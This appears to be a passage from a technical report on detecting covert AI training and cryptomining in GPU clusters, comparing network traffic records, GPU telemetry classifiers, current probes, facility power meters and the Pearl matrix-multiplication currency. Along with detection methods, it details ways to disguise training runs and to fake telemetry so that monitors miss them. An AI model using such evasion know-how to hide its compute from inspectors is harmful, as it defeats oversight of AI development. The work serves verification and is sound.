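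One program can also produce several patterns. In *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns*, Whalen, Engle and colleagues (2012) first looked for exact matches in the network of messages between processors. This failed when the number of processors changed, and some programs also communicated differently depending on their input. The team then compared the mix of message types each processor sent, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that CJ-Sniffer applies to mining delays. The equivalent changes in AI training would be to the number of GPUs, the batch size or the type of parallelism.

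In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues propose classifying workloads from measurements taken by chips or network switches. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier that recognized communication between GPUs during training from NVLink readings in GPU telemetry, even when the researchers tried to disguise it.

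### Telling covert training from permitted training

On a cluster built for training, recognizing a training run is only the start. The operator also needs to know whether the run was allowed, and can only find out by comparing the traffic with what the user declared:

| Covert run | Evidence on the internal network |
|---|---|
| Multi-node training on nodes with no scheduled job | Large transfers where there should be none |
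| Multi-node training declared as inference | Gradients as well as activations |
| Training a much larger model than declared | Too much data per step for the declared model |
| Training a permitted model on forbidden data | None |
| Training within a single node | Little or none |

Inference (running a finished model) has no backward pass, so if several nodes share an inference job through pipeline parallelism, activations should travel forward without gradients of similar size coming back. This asymmetry may be easier to spot than an all-reduce. When Konishi and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 32 nodes, pipeline transfers took 91% of the communication time measured on one GPU, and the gradient all-reduce took 4%. Reinforcement learning would complicate the comparison because it alternates between inference and training.

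The amount of data gives a rough estimate of model size. Rearranging the all-reduce formula gives

gradient size = data sent per GPU × N / (2(N − 1)).

If each of eight GPUs sends 24.5 GB per step, the gradients take up 14 GB. That could mean 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each or 3.5 billion at 4 bytes. A common memory-saving method splits the parameters among the GPUs and sends about 50% more data. If the job uses it, the model might have only 2.3 to 4.7 billion parameters. An operator could still notice that a job declared as training a 500-million-parameter model sends far too much data.

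Traffic measurements of this kind cannot reveal forbidden training data or the purpose of a run, because neither affects the size of the gradients.

A user could also try to make covert training resemble a permitted job. Peisert argues that this would probably slow the program, perhaps substantially, because developers usually arrange a program's communication for speed. The argument is reasonable for users who need results quickly, but weaker for those who pay nothing for the GPUs or choose a training method that needs little communication.

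### Fine-tuning on a single node

The eight GPUs in the all-reduce example would often share one node, in which case all 24.5 GB would travel over NVLink and none would pass through the network switches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes tapping the connections between individual chips as very difficult. Taps between servers are easier to install but would miss this traffic.

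On SAKURAONE, single-node jobs made up 76.9% of all jobs but used only 1.8% of the GPU time, while jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3% and used 73.3%. A sensor on the internal network could therefore observe most of the computing while missing most of the jobs. These shares come from one medical language-model project, and a cluster with many small research groups would probably do more of its computing in single-node jobs.

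One node is enough for useful work on a large model. In a benchmark, Konishi and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a single node in 28 minutes. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

LoRA would keep traffic low even across several nodes. If the added part has 50 million parameters, its gradients total 100 MB at 2 bytes per parameter, compared with 140 GB for the full model. An operator who set an alarm for transfers as large as those in full training would miss the LoRA run.

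The fine-tuning job might download the original model and a dataset through the gateway, then upload about 100 MB of results. Permitted jobs do the same. If the model is already on the cluster's shared storage and the user leaves the results there, the gateway may carry no traffic from the job. The operator would then have to rely on other measurements, such as power draw. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used power draw to distinguish training from inference on a single GPU.

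### Training across the internet with rare synchronization

Ordinary data parallelism would be hard to run over the internet. If two sites trained the 7-billion-parameter model together, each would have to send 14 GB per step. With three-second steps, that is 37 gigabits per second in each direction.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, needs far less. Each site trains its own copy of the model, typically for several hundred steps. The sites then exchange the accumulated changes to their parameters, combine them and continue from the shared result. In the example, an exchange every 500 steps would send 14 GB every 25 minutes, an average of 75 megabits per second.

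A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges different parts of the model at different times, which makes the traffic steadier. It also uses fewer bits per value. At 4 bits instead of 16, average traffic falls to about 19 megabits per second.

Even this produces far more traffic than mining. At 19 megabits per second, each site would send about 200 GB a day, while the Monero messages described earlier came to about 2.5 MB. But a single DiLoCo exchange is as large as a checkpoint of the same model, so it could look like a checkpoint upload.

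The return traffic is a better clue, because a job that saves a checkpoint sends a lot of data and receives little, whereas a DiLoCo site receives about as much as it sends, at regular intervals for as long as the run lasts. An operator could look for this balance in ordinary flow records. Streaming DiLoCo would make the intervals harder to see, but the site would still send and receive similar amounts overall. Permitted federated training has the same pattern, so the operator would still have to check who is at the other end.

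The method could also hide training inside a cluster. If a user placed one full copy of the model on each of eight nodes and synchronized them every 500 steps, each copy would send 24.5 GB every 25 minutes, an average of 16 MB per second, or 0.03% of a 400-gigabit link. A one-minute recording like LLMPrism's would contain an exchange only about one time in 25. An operator who suspects such a run needs hours of records, which take little storage if they contain only addresses, times and sizes.

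Some covert work might send even less traffic out of the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that monitors everything entering or leaving a cluster. The paper leaves open how serious a threat covert workloads with very little outbound traffic would be, and suggests developing taps for the internal network as an additional safeguard.

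### Why there is no server to probe

The GPUs in a training run don't need to respond to unknown machines, as a mining pool does to gain new customers. A launcher starts all the participants together and gives them the information they need to connect to each other. RDMA makes probing even harder, because a network card discards data that doesn't carry the right connection number and memory key.

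A training run that recruits volunteers over the internet would be an exception, because its coordinating server has to respond to newcomers. An operator could in principle probe that server as it would a mining pool. But a private DiLoCo run between two clusters could reject connections from unknown addresses.

A reply would also be less informative than one from a mining pool, because permitted training jobs would respond to a "training probe" in the same way as covert ones. The probe would therefore confirm about the same share of correct alarms (s) as of false alarms (q), and a reply would leave the odds that an alarm is correct roughly unchanged.

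### Checking the scheduler and the operator's own machines

The most practical substitute is to compare the traffic with the scheduler's records. The operator groups the GPUs that communicate with each other, as LLMPrism does, and checks each group against the list of jobs. A group that includes nodes from two unrelated jobs, or nodes with no job, needs an explanation. The grouping worked on 2,880 GPUs, but its accuracy at finding concealed training has not been measured. The operator would also have to exclude shared storage and monitoring services, which would otherwise link unrelated jobs into one large group.

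Whalen, Peisert and Bishop suggest a way to check the type of computation as well. The operator would build a statistical model of each authorized program's communication, then flag any job that fits none of the models. Their experiment tested whether the classifier could name a known program, an easier task than recognizing an unknown one. On a research cluster, new software would probably cause many false alarms.

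The operator can also query training software on the cluster's own machines. Ray's job service, for example, responds without checking who is asking, the flaw that ShadowRay exploited. A list of running jobs from an undeclared Ray service would be strong evidence. A user who wants to hide could require a password, change the port or avoid such services, so the lack of a reply means little.

On many clusters the operator has administrator access and can list running programs directly, which is simpler than querying them over the network. Network queries are more useful when a rootkit like SANSAR's falsifies that list, or when customers rent whole machines and the operator cannot access their software.

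### Limiting bandwidth and testing memory

A more active approach is to briefly reduce a node's bandwidth and watch which jobs slow down. In the 7-billion-parameter example, suppose each of the eight GPUs is in a different node. Over a 400-gigabit link, each GPU needs about half a second to send its 24.5 GB. If the rest of the step takes 2.5 seconds, limiting one node to 40 gigabits per second would lengthen the step from 3 seconds to about 7.4.

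All eight GPUs would slow down, because a ring all-reduce runs only as fast as its slowest link. The operator would therefore learn which nodes depend on each other. A miner or a single-node job would continue at nearly full speed, and so would a DiLoCo run unless the test coincided with an exchange.

Evidence from accidental congestion supports the premise that training slows when bandwidth falls. Jiang and colleagues describe an episode in which average bandwidth on some switches fell from the usual 100–180 gigabits per second to about 30–60. They also cite a finding that network congestion caused more than 81% of slowdowns in large training jobs. Neither result provides a recall or false positive rate for a deliberate test.

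The test has two serious drawbacks. It disrupts permitted jobs, and stalling a 1,024-GPU job for 30 seconds wastes about 8.5 GPU-hours. It also can't distinguish training from other closely coupled work, such as a weather simulation that exchanges data at every step. An operator could reasonably use it on a few suspicious nodes after checking the scheduler, but not routinely across the cluster.

A permanent limit on the bandwidth between groups of chips would prevent some covert training instead of detecting it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses setting the limit low enough that the chips can't take part in a large training run. At 1 megabit per second, for example, sending 14 GB would take 31 hours. The limit could suit nodes reserved for text inference, but it might prevent permitted work with images or video. Scher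 and Thiergart also note that new training methods could make such limits less effective. Methods like DiLoCo are an example.

Baker and colleagues propose a check that is closer to a probe. A device on the network would upload random data to the cluster and then verify that the data fills most of the cluster's memory, leaving little room for a model in training. Avesani and colleagues estimate that training often needs four to ten times as much memory as the model itself, so the 7-billion-parameter model would need about 56 to 140 GB.

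On a node with eight 80 GB GPUs, the check would have to account for more than 584 of the 640 GB to rule out a run at the lower end of that range. A LoRA run could fit in less than the remaining 56 GB. The user could also move the model into the node's main memory during the check, so the device would have to fill that memory too, which is 1.5 terabytes per node on SAKURAONE. Because the check displaces whatever is running, it would work best on nodes that are supposed to be idle.

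## Detecting hidden training from GPU telemetry and power

A covert training run may have no server to probe, but it still makes a GPU draw power, warm up and fill its memory. Measuring these effects could therefore be used instead of probing to confirm or dismiss an alarm raised by network monitoring.

Cloud providers want to detect hidden training by their tenants. A developer could split one large training run among several providers to stay under a reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that providers could notice this only if each could recognize training on its own GPUs. A tenant normally controls only its own programs, so the provider can read the GPUs' telemetry itself. Outside verifiers, such as inspectors under an international agreement, want to check the operator, which controls all the software that reports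 on the hardware. They therefore need tamper-resistant chips or a separate meter.

### Earlier detection of mining from hardware readings

Researchers used hardware readings to detect mining before they used them to detect training. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) used hardware performance counters, processor registers that count events such as cache misses. A miner keeps repeating one algorithm, so it triggers certain events far more often than others. The team recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second while two laptops mined 11 currencies or did other demanding work, such as video encoding. Five seconds of readings were enough for near-perfect classification. A miner could slow down or run extra calculations to obscure the pattern, but either would reduce its earnings.

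That test covered only mining on CPUs. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth, 2023) added the GPU's fan speed, temperature, power and utilization to the CPU counters. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) gives that method's detection rate as 99.86%.

Tanana's detector applies a few fixed thresholds to GPU readings. Miners occupied at least 96% of the GPU's memory and kept its utilization almost constant. The detector caught eight of ten miner configurations and wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs. None of the legitimate programs trained an AI model, and Tanana is unsure whether the method would work while a training job runs on the same machine. A training job that fills the memory and keeps the GPU steadily busy could meet the same thresholds as a miner.

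*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared mining with deep-learning training. The researchers placed a magnetic sensor costing about $3 against the outside of a computer and recorded the magnetic field from the GPU's power lines. On one GPU model, mining produced a sharp peak at about 1.5 kHz that was absent during training, graphics, video and physics simulation. The peak arises because many mining algorithms alternate between calculation and memory reads, and it vanished when the researchers removed either part. Across 14 GPU models, the detector found over 98% of mining on average, with a false positive rate below 0.7%. Malware on the computer can't alter the readings because the sensor isn't connected to the computer.

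*CryingJackpot* (Gomes, Dias and Correia, 2020) combines hardware readings with network flows on Windows computers. It groups machines by similar behavior and reports any machine that ends up alone. Its F1 score reached 0.97, but an intruder who mined on 60 nodes might produce a group of 60 instead of an outlier. Gomes and colleagues also warn that resource use alone can't guarantee detection on machines with heavy legitimate workloads, which training clusters normally run.

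### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings from Nvidia's NVML library, taken once a second. They are GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data that the GPU sends and receives over its connection to the rest of the machine. Taking these readings doesn't noticeably slow the job.

The two researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200:

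| Workload | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Image and language models, LoRA, 421 disguised runs |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | 36 runs of mining, scientific computing, rendering, idle GPUs |

They cut each run into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 statistics per window. These included averages, spreads, the strength of any repeating cycle and the growth of memory use in the first 30 seconds. A random forest of 400 trees then estimated the probability of training.

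Accuracy was 98.2%, with a precision of 97.4%, a recall of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 3.06%. Windows from the same run were never split between the training and test data, which avoids one problem that may have inflated CryptoCatch's results. The training data could still include other runs of the same workload. When Rahman and Tajdari held out whole workloads, accuracy on undisguised work was 97.6%, so this overlap made little difference.

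The classifier also worked on GPU models that were not in its training data. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4%. It did much worse when they trained it on only one, especially when they trained it on a consumer chip and tested it on datacenter chips.

For practical use, the researchers split the decision between two forests. The first decides whether the GPU is running AI work at all, mainly from memory use, sustained utilization and power, so it has to separate mining from training. The second distinguishes training from inference by the shape and repetition of the readings rather than their absolute level, so it depends less on the particular chip and model.

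Mining and training probably differ in their rhythm as well. A miner repeats the same short calculation without pause, while a training job has steps, checkpoints and a start-up phase in which its memory fills. The headline results pool mining with inference, rendering and other work, so they don't show how often the classifier confuses mining with training. (Mining by matrix multiplication, as in the currency Pearl, could make the two harder to separate.)

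Power readings alone can't reliably distinguish training from inference. A training step uses about three times the energy of inference on the same number of tokens, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. But the readings don't include the number of tokens, and a busy inference job can draw as much power as a training job. A single snapshot of the ratio of calculations to memory traffic isn't enough either, since that ratio fell within the range for training in 101 of 286 inference configurations. The classifier therefore needs the pattern over time.

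Over five rounds, the researchers invented ways to disguise training runs and retrained the classifier to recognize them. It learned to detect every disguise it had seen. Its detection rate averaged 95.2% on families of disguise absent from its training data, but fell to 43–87% when the disguise's designer had studied the classifier. LoRA runs were the hardest to find, because they change only a small part of the model. Disguised runs on several GPUs were all detectable at 99.6% or better, though no test used more than one node.

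All of this depends on accurate readings, which an intruder can fake, as SANSAR's modified library has already shown in the field. An external power meter provides a partial check. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug over 13,571 seconds. During ordinary work, the two rose and fell almost one for one, with a typical error of 38 watts. The plug also exposed some disguises that kept the CPU unusually busy, because they raised the computer's power draw but not the GPU's.

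### The current in a GPU's power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in current, around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, so they did not need the GPU's own readings. They sampled the probe about ten million times a second. Their main dataset has 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A two-stage random forest distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. The F1 score, averaged over the three classes, was 0.955.

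The clearest sign of training is the optimizer update, the moment at the end of a step when the GPU changes the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this phase, so the calculating units are less busy and the current dips. The researchers measure the dip as

depth = 1 − lowest 20-millisecond average / median level.

If the median level is 100 and the lowest average is 32, the depth is 0.68, which is typical of the disguised LoRA runs. An idle GPU also draws less current, so the rule requires most of the signal during the dip to lie below 10 kHz, as in an optimizer update.

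Another 680 recordings covered four ways of disguising training. A forest was tested on each disguise after being trained on the other three. It found at least 99% of training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, which used LoRA, it found 48–88%, depending on the model, and the dip rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28–69%.

None of the 25 non-AI workloads in these tests was a miner, so the results don't show how mining would be classified. The inference recordings cover only prefill, the phase in which a model reads a prompt, and not the generation of an answer. A classifier trained on this data could therefore misjudge a normal chatbot service.

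### The rhythm of training in a facility's power draw

An inspector may get access to a building's power supply but not to individual GPUs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for training in the building's power draw. During synchronized training on many GPUs, power falls by about 30% each time the chips exchange gradients, roughly once a second. The timing drifts as chips warm up or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal.

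Their method follows the frequency as it moves:

1. It cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It gives each frequency a contrast, the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
4. It searches for the path through the frames with the best score. A path gains the contrast of every frequency it visits and loses one point for each step to a neighboring frequency.

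The final score is

V = (total contrast − total steps moved) / number of frames.

The search uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best path without trying each one separately. A steady rhythm three times as strong as the median scores ln 3, or about 1.10, which is above the alarm threshold of about 0.91. If that rhythm moved by one step every other frame, its score would fall to about 0.6 and raise no alarm. A rhythm five times as strong as the median would still score about 1.1 with the same movement. In one inference example without a dominant rhythm, the best path scored 0.73.

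In simulation, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from a single five-minute recording, at a false positive rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was stable, but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it filters out fast changes before sampling, it needs about 3.4 readings a second. A one-second average would cancel a cycle that repeats every second, so NVML readings taken once a second are too slow for this method, although they suit Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

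Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways for an operator to disguise the rhythm. Only one hid a large share of the recordings, up to 73% of the five-minute windows. A run that lasts all day gives the inspector many more chances. For each window, the day-long test calculates p, the share of harmless windows that score at least as high, and converts it into a weight:

e = 1 / (2√p).

The test multiplies the weights together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. With 5,000 harmless windows for comparison, the largest possible weight is about 35, so two extremely unusual windows in a row can trigger it. A window with a middling score has a weight of about 0.7, which lowers the product.

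After a day, the test had caught 87% of the runs with the strongest disguise, at a false positive rate of about 0.1% per run. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would probably escape however long the inspector watched, because their weights did not grow on average. In experiments with a small language model, the disguises that worked needed 93–267% more computation to train the model equally well. A user who pays nothing for the GPUs may not mind the extra computation, but the run would also take longer, giving the meter more time to detect it.

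The simulated inference is the weakest part of this evidence. Published measurements support the model of training power, but the team designed its own inference model and has not checked it against real recordings. Energy storage between the GPUs and the meter could also smooth the power rhythm, and a facility might install it for ordinary reasons.

The tracker also detects any load with the right rhythm, even one that trains no model. The team simulated five such loads, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and a repeating power-control cycle. Classifiers that combined the tracker's score with other features labeled at least 97% of each load's recordings as training.

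### How much computation a power meter can rule out

A power meter could also limit the total amount of hidden work, since every calculation uses energy. The same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much could escape notice. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. Leaving aside cooling and other overhead, the hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity can reach

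h × (highest declared cost − lowest declared cost) / lowest hidden cost,

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses and each cost is the energy per operation. Suppose the declared work uses half the capacity and costs between 1.0 and 1.4 units per operation, while hidden work costs 0.8. The meter can't then exclude hidden work equal to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 25% of capacity.

Hidden work must also fit into the machine's free time. It may use a faster number format than the declared work, so the limit on hidden work can exceed 100% of declared capacity. From measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs, researchers estimated a worst case of 116%. They also built a schedule that hid at least 41%. If the inspector can re-run the declared work under known conditions, and other restrictions apply, the limit falls to 5.9%. If these results carried over to the hypothetical cluster of 1,024 GPUs,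 41% would equal the full-time work of about 420 GPUs, and 5.9% that of about 60. Total energy is therefore weak evidence unless the inspector also knows a lot about the declared work.

### Comparing the current with declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether a GPU is doing only what its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. The method needs recordings of permitted work but no examples of training.

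Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, using a language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson trained an isolation forest on 25 features of each five-second window of these activities. This method repeatedly splits the data at random values and gives higher scores to windows that take fewer splits to separate from the rest. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in a second set of permitted recordings would exceed it. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

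The method flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including five kinds of disguised training. On the test day, Kimpson hid short training episodes between periods of inference, and the monitor detected all 188 that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already active at the start of 47 episodes. In 8.8 hours of permitted use, the monitor raised one alarm, which occurred during idle time. Less than half an hour of that use was inference and the rest was idle time, so the true alarm rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

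Whether the method works depends on the recordings of permitted activity. When they left out a permitted activity entirely, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly during it, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Including training in the recordings is more dangerous. Once training made up about 5% of the set used to fix the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed one kind of hidden training, and it raised no alarms on permitted work that would reveal the mistake. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and later test the monitor with known training. They should also record over several days, because a monitor that relied on a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of text generation from the other days.

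Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published random forest classifiers, trained elsewhere, to the new recordings. The one trained on disguised runs labeled all permitted prompt reading as training. The other mostly avoided that error but missed the best-hidden training run.

### Comparison with network methods

The methods observe different parts of a cluster and depend on different equipment:

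| Method | What it measures | What must be trustworthy | Cost | What it reveals about a tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow classifier and pool probe | Outbound connections | Gateway sensor | One sensor, plus probes to strangers' servers | Destinations and times |
| Internal traffic records | Transfers between nodes | Switches | Low if the switches can export records | Job size, parallelism and step times |
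| GPU telemetry | Activity of each GPU | Software on the node | Almost none | When and how intensively the tenant computes |
| Current probe | Power cable of each GPU | Probe and its physical security | One probe per GPU | The same in more detail, possibly including the model's design |
| Facility power meter | Total power behind the meter | Meter | One or a few meters | Rhythm of the largest jobs |

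GPU telemetry covers the main gap in internal network monitoring, which can miss a fine-tuning run on a single node because the run sends almost no traffic over that network. It is also the only one of the three hardware methods that an operator could deploy across an existing cluster within days. The hypothetical cluster would need 1,024 current probes. At two bytes per sample, each probe would record about 35 gigabytes a day at Kimpson's sampling rate, or 1.7 terabytes at Gargiulo and Kulp's. Nine telemetry readings a second produce only a few megabytes a day.

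Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no model weights, training data or settings. Fast physical measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical signals. Their own classifier needs less detail, since its F1 fell only from 0.955 to 0.928 when they reduced the sampling rate from ten million to 38,000 samples a second. An inspector could therefore record at the lower rate and collect less of the information a tenant would want to protect.

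### A 3% false positive rate among permitted training jobs

A false positive rate of about 3% is the share of non-training work that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistakes for training. On a training cluster, most false alarms would come from somewhere else. Suppose the hypothetical cluster runs 10,000 jobs, of which 9,500 are permitted training, 495 are permitted inference or other work, and five are covert training declared as inference. The classifier could check either every job or only the 500 declared as something other than training:

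| | Every job | Jobs not declared as training |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs checked | 10,000 | 500 |
| Covert training flagged | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Permitted training flagged | 9,396 | 0 |
| Other permitted work flagged | 15 | 15 |
| Precision for covert training | 0.05% | 25% |

If the classifier checks every job, f in the precision formula is about 94%, because permitted training jobs are correctly labelled as training but count as false positives in a search for unsanctioned training. Even a perfect classifier would then have no better precision than picking jobs at random. On such a cluster, a useful classifier has to distinguish unsanctioned training from permitted training.

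If users declare whether each job trains a model, the classifier only has to check for training in the jobs declared as non-training. It still finds the same covert runs, but with 15 false alarms instead of more than 9,400. Schedulers don't commonly record whether a job trains a model, so the operator would have to add that field and require users to fill it in.

The calculation treats each job as one decision, but the published rates apply to 30-second windows. An inference job that runs for a day has 2,880 windows, and at a rate of 3.06% about 88 of them would be misclassified as training. The operator could require many positive windows before raising an alarm, or raise the classifier's threshold and accept lower recall. Neither would help much with an unusual inference service that resembles training all day.

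Declarations don't help if a user declares one training run and carries out another. Kimpson's method would probably miss this too. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the forest's training data, the method flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run. It had learned to accept training in general, or at least training of the same model. The method therefore suits nodes reserved for inference, where the list of permitted work is short, better than research nodes, where users start new experiments every day.

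### Telemetry as a second stage for mining alarms

Mining is easier to handle because the operator can instead check whether a GPU assigned to a training job is doing something else. The classifier correctly labels 96.9% of non-training work and mislabels 1.1% of training. If those rates hold for mining, a non-training label on a node already flagged by a network alarm would multiply the odds of mining by 0.969 / 0.011, or about 88.

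In the earlier example, the flow classifier raised 4.4 correct alarms and 385 false ones a day. If all of them came from nodes with declared training jobs, the telemetry check would leave about four of each, raising precision from 1.1% to about 50%. A probe does better when a miner connects directly to a responsive pool, but the telemetry check also works when Tor or a tunnel hides the pool. The operator could probe first and use the telemetry check only when the server doesn't give a mining reply.

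The check needs readings from the right GPU. NVML reports each GPU separately, so a miner on one otherwise idle GPU can still be detected when the other seven are busy. If the miner shares a GPU with a real training job, the readings combine both workloads, and Rahman and Tajdari's results don't show which label the classifier would choose. The operator should therefore not dismiss a network alarm just because the GPU also appears to be training.

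## Pearl: mining by matrix multiplication

GPU telemetry can confirm a mining alarm only if mining looks different from AI work on the GPU. Mining Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in spring 2026, may not look different, because its miners multiply matrices, which is also the main operation in training and inference. In principle, a GPU can run a language model and mine with the same multiplications.

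### How a matrix product becomes a lottery ticket

A Bitcoin miner hashes a block of data with one nonce after another, and the hashes have no other use. Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, describe the scheme behind Pearl, in which the miner chooses two matrices, A and B, and multiplies them. (Weinstein also runs Pearl Research Labs, the company that developed the currency.) The miner proceeds as follows:

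1. It hashes A and B together with data from the current block, which prevents it from changing the matrices later.
2. It derives two noise matrices, E and F, from the result and adds them to A and B.
3. It multiplies the noisy matrices in small tiles, keeping a running total for each tile of the product.
4. It hashes these running totals. A hash below the pool's target earns a share.
5. If it wants the real product, it subtracts the effect of the noise, AF + E(B + F).

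Here is a miniature version with tiles of a single number. Semicolons separate the rows:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| A | [1, 2; 3, 4] |
| B | [5, 6; 7, 8] |
| E | [1, −1; 2, −2] |
| F | [1, −1; 1, −1] |
| A + E | [2, 1; 5, 2] |
| B + F | [6, 5; 8, 7] |
| Noisy product | [20, 17; 46, 39] |
| Effect of the noise | [1, −5; 3, −11] |
| Real product AB | [19, 22; 43, 50] |

The miner computes the top-left entry of the noisy product in two steps, 2 × 6 = 12 and then 12 + 1 × 8 = 20. Each of the four entries has two running totals, so this multiplication gives eight values to hash.

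Suppose the top-left entry wins. The miner sends the first row of A and the first column of B, with a short proof that both belong to the matrices it hashed at the start. The pool works out the noise for that row and column, recomputes 12 and 20, and checks the hash, all without the rest of either matrix.

Because the noise has a simple structure (low rank), removing it takes only on the order of n²r operations for n × n matrices and noise of rank r, compared with n³ for the multiplication. But the same structure would let a dishonest miner choose matrices full of zeros and compute the final product with little work, so miners have to hash the running totals rather than the final product. Komargodski and Weinstein conjecture, but don't prove, that nobody can compute all of these totals with much less work than an ordinary multiplication.

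As a result, a miner earns as much by multiplying zeros or random numbers as by multiplying the weights of a real model. The network checks that the miner did the multiplication, but not whether the result was useful to anyone.

Mining can slow down the AI work it runs alongside. Komargodski and Weinstein timed the full procedure on five layer shapes from Llama and DeepSeek models. It took 8–34% longer than the same multiplication in Nvidia's standard library. Compared with the multiplication routine in vLLM, a common inference program, it ranged from 32% faster to 22% slower.

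### The estimate of 320,000 GPUs

Most miners appear to use random matrices. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimated that Pearl's network was equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090 graphics cards, drew 112 megawatts and produced no useful AI computation.

The first two figures are conversions from the network's total speed of 24 exahashes per second, and imply 75 terahashes per second and 350 watts per card. Basu's own classification puts the RTX 3090 between 75 and 120 terahashes per second, so the equivalent number of cards could be as low as 200,000. Many miners also use other GPUs, which draw different amounts of power.

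Basu had three kinds of evidence that the work was useless:

- *The miners.* Data from AlphaPool, a pool with about 21% of the network's speed, covered 8,012 machines belonging to its 15 most active miners. All appeared to have hardware that could run inference.
- *The software.* Basu searched the readable text inside alpha-miner, which the study describes as the dominant mining program. It contained 4,803 terms related to matrix multiplication and mining, and none related to common AI software.
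- *The checks.* All 20 proofs that Basu made from random matrices passed Pearl's verification code at reduced difficulty. AlphaPool later accepted 44 shares from Basu's own miner, which does no AI work.

This is good evidence that Pearl doesn't require useful work and that a popular miner doesn't do any. It doesn't establish that the whole network does no useful work, because 79% of the network's speed was outside AlphaPool and Basu didn't inspect the software on each machine. Philpot (2026) says in *Pearl (PRL)* that Pearl's official pool accepts only H100 and H200 datacenter GPUs, which are more likely to be running real inference.

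Pearl Research Labs doesn't appear to have replied to the study directly. *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) identifies Pearl's partnership with the cloud company Together AI as the likely defence. *Together AI and Pearl Research Labs Team Up to Reduce the Cost* (Arora, Cases and colleagues, 2026) describes taking proofs from the multiplications of real training and inference. Together AI sells access to a model that runs this way at a discount of more than 25%.

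Basu answers that Together AI's GPUs do this inference separately from the mining network, and that mining income only subsidizes the price. The study includes no measurements of those GPUs, so it can't show whether this is true. Philpot's more cautious view, that the great majority of Pearl mining is work nobody asked for, fits the evidence better than "zero".

In early June 2026, the pool MiningBoard listed the network at 24.5 exahashes per second, close to Basu's figure. The network's size in December may be very different, since mining income was already falling quickly. Philpot cites a tracker whose estimate of daily income from an RTX 5090 fell from about $34 to $17 within weeks.

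At the prices Basu used, an H100 earned $1.63 an hour and cost $1.50 to rent. That is a thin margin for a paying customer, but an intruder pays no rent and would have made about $314 a day from one node with eight H100s.

### What Pearl mining looks like on the GPU

Basu also took readings during mining, on an RTX 3090 and an AMD MI300X. The GPUs were 95–100% busy, but used only 2.7–3.7 gigabytes of memory and less than 30% of their memory bandwidth. Basu expects a large language model to need 16–40 gigabytes and 60–80% of the bandwidth, but didn't run one for comparison.

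No published test seems to have applied a telemetry classifier or a current probe to Pearl, so its effect on them can only be inferred. A simple Pearl miner's low memory use should distinguish it from most work on large models, but not necessarily from training a small one. Low memory use would also defeat Tanana's detector, which relies on a miner filling the GPU's memory. A miner could also reserve 40 gigabytes without using it, while barely slowing down.

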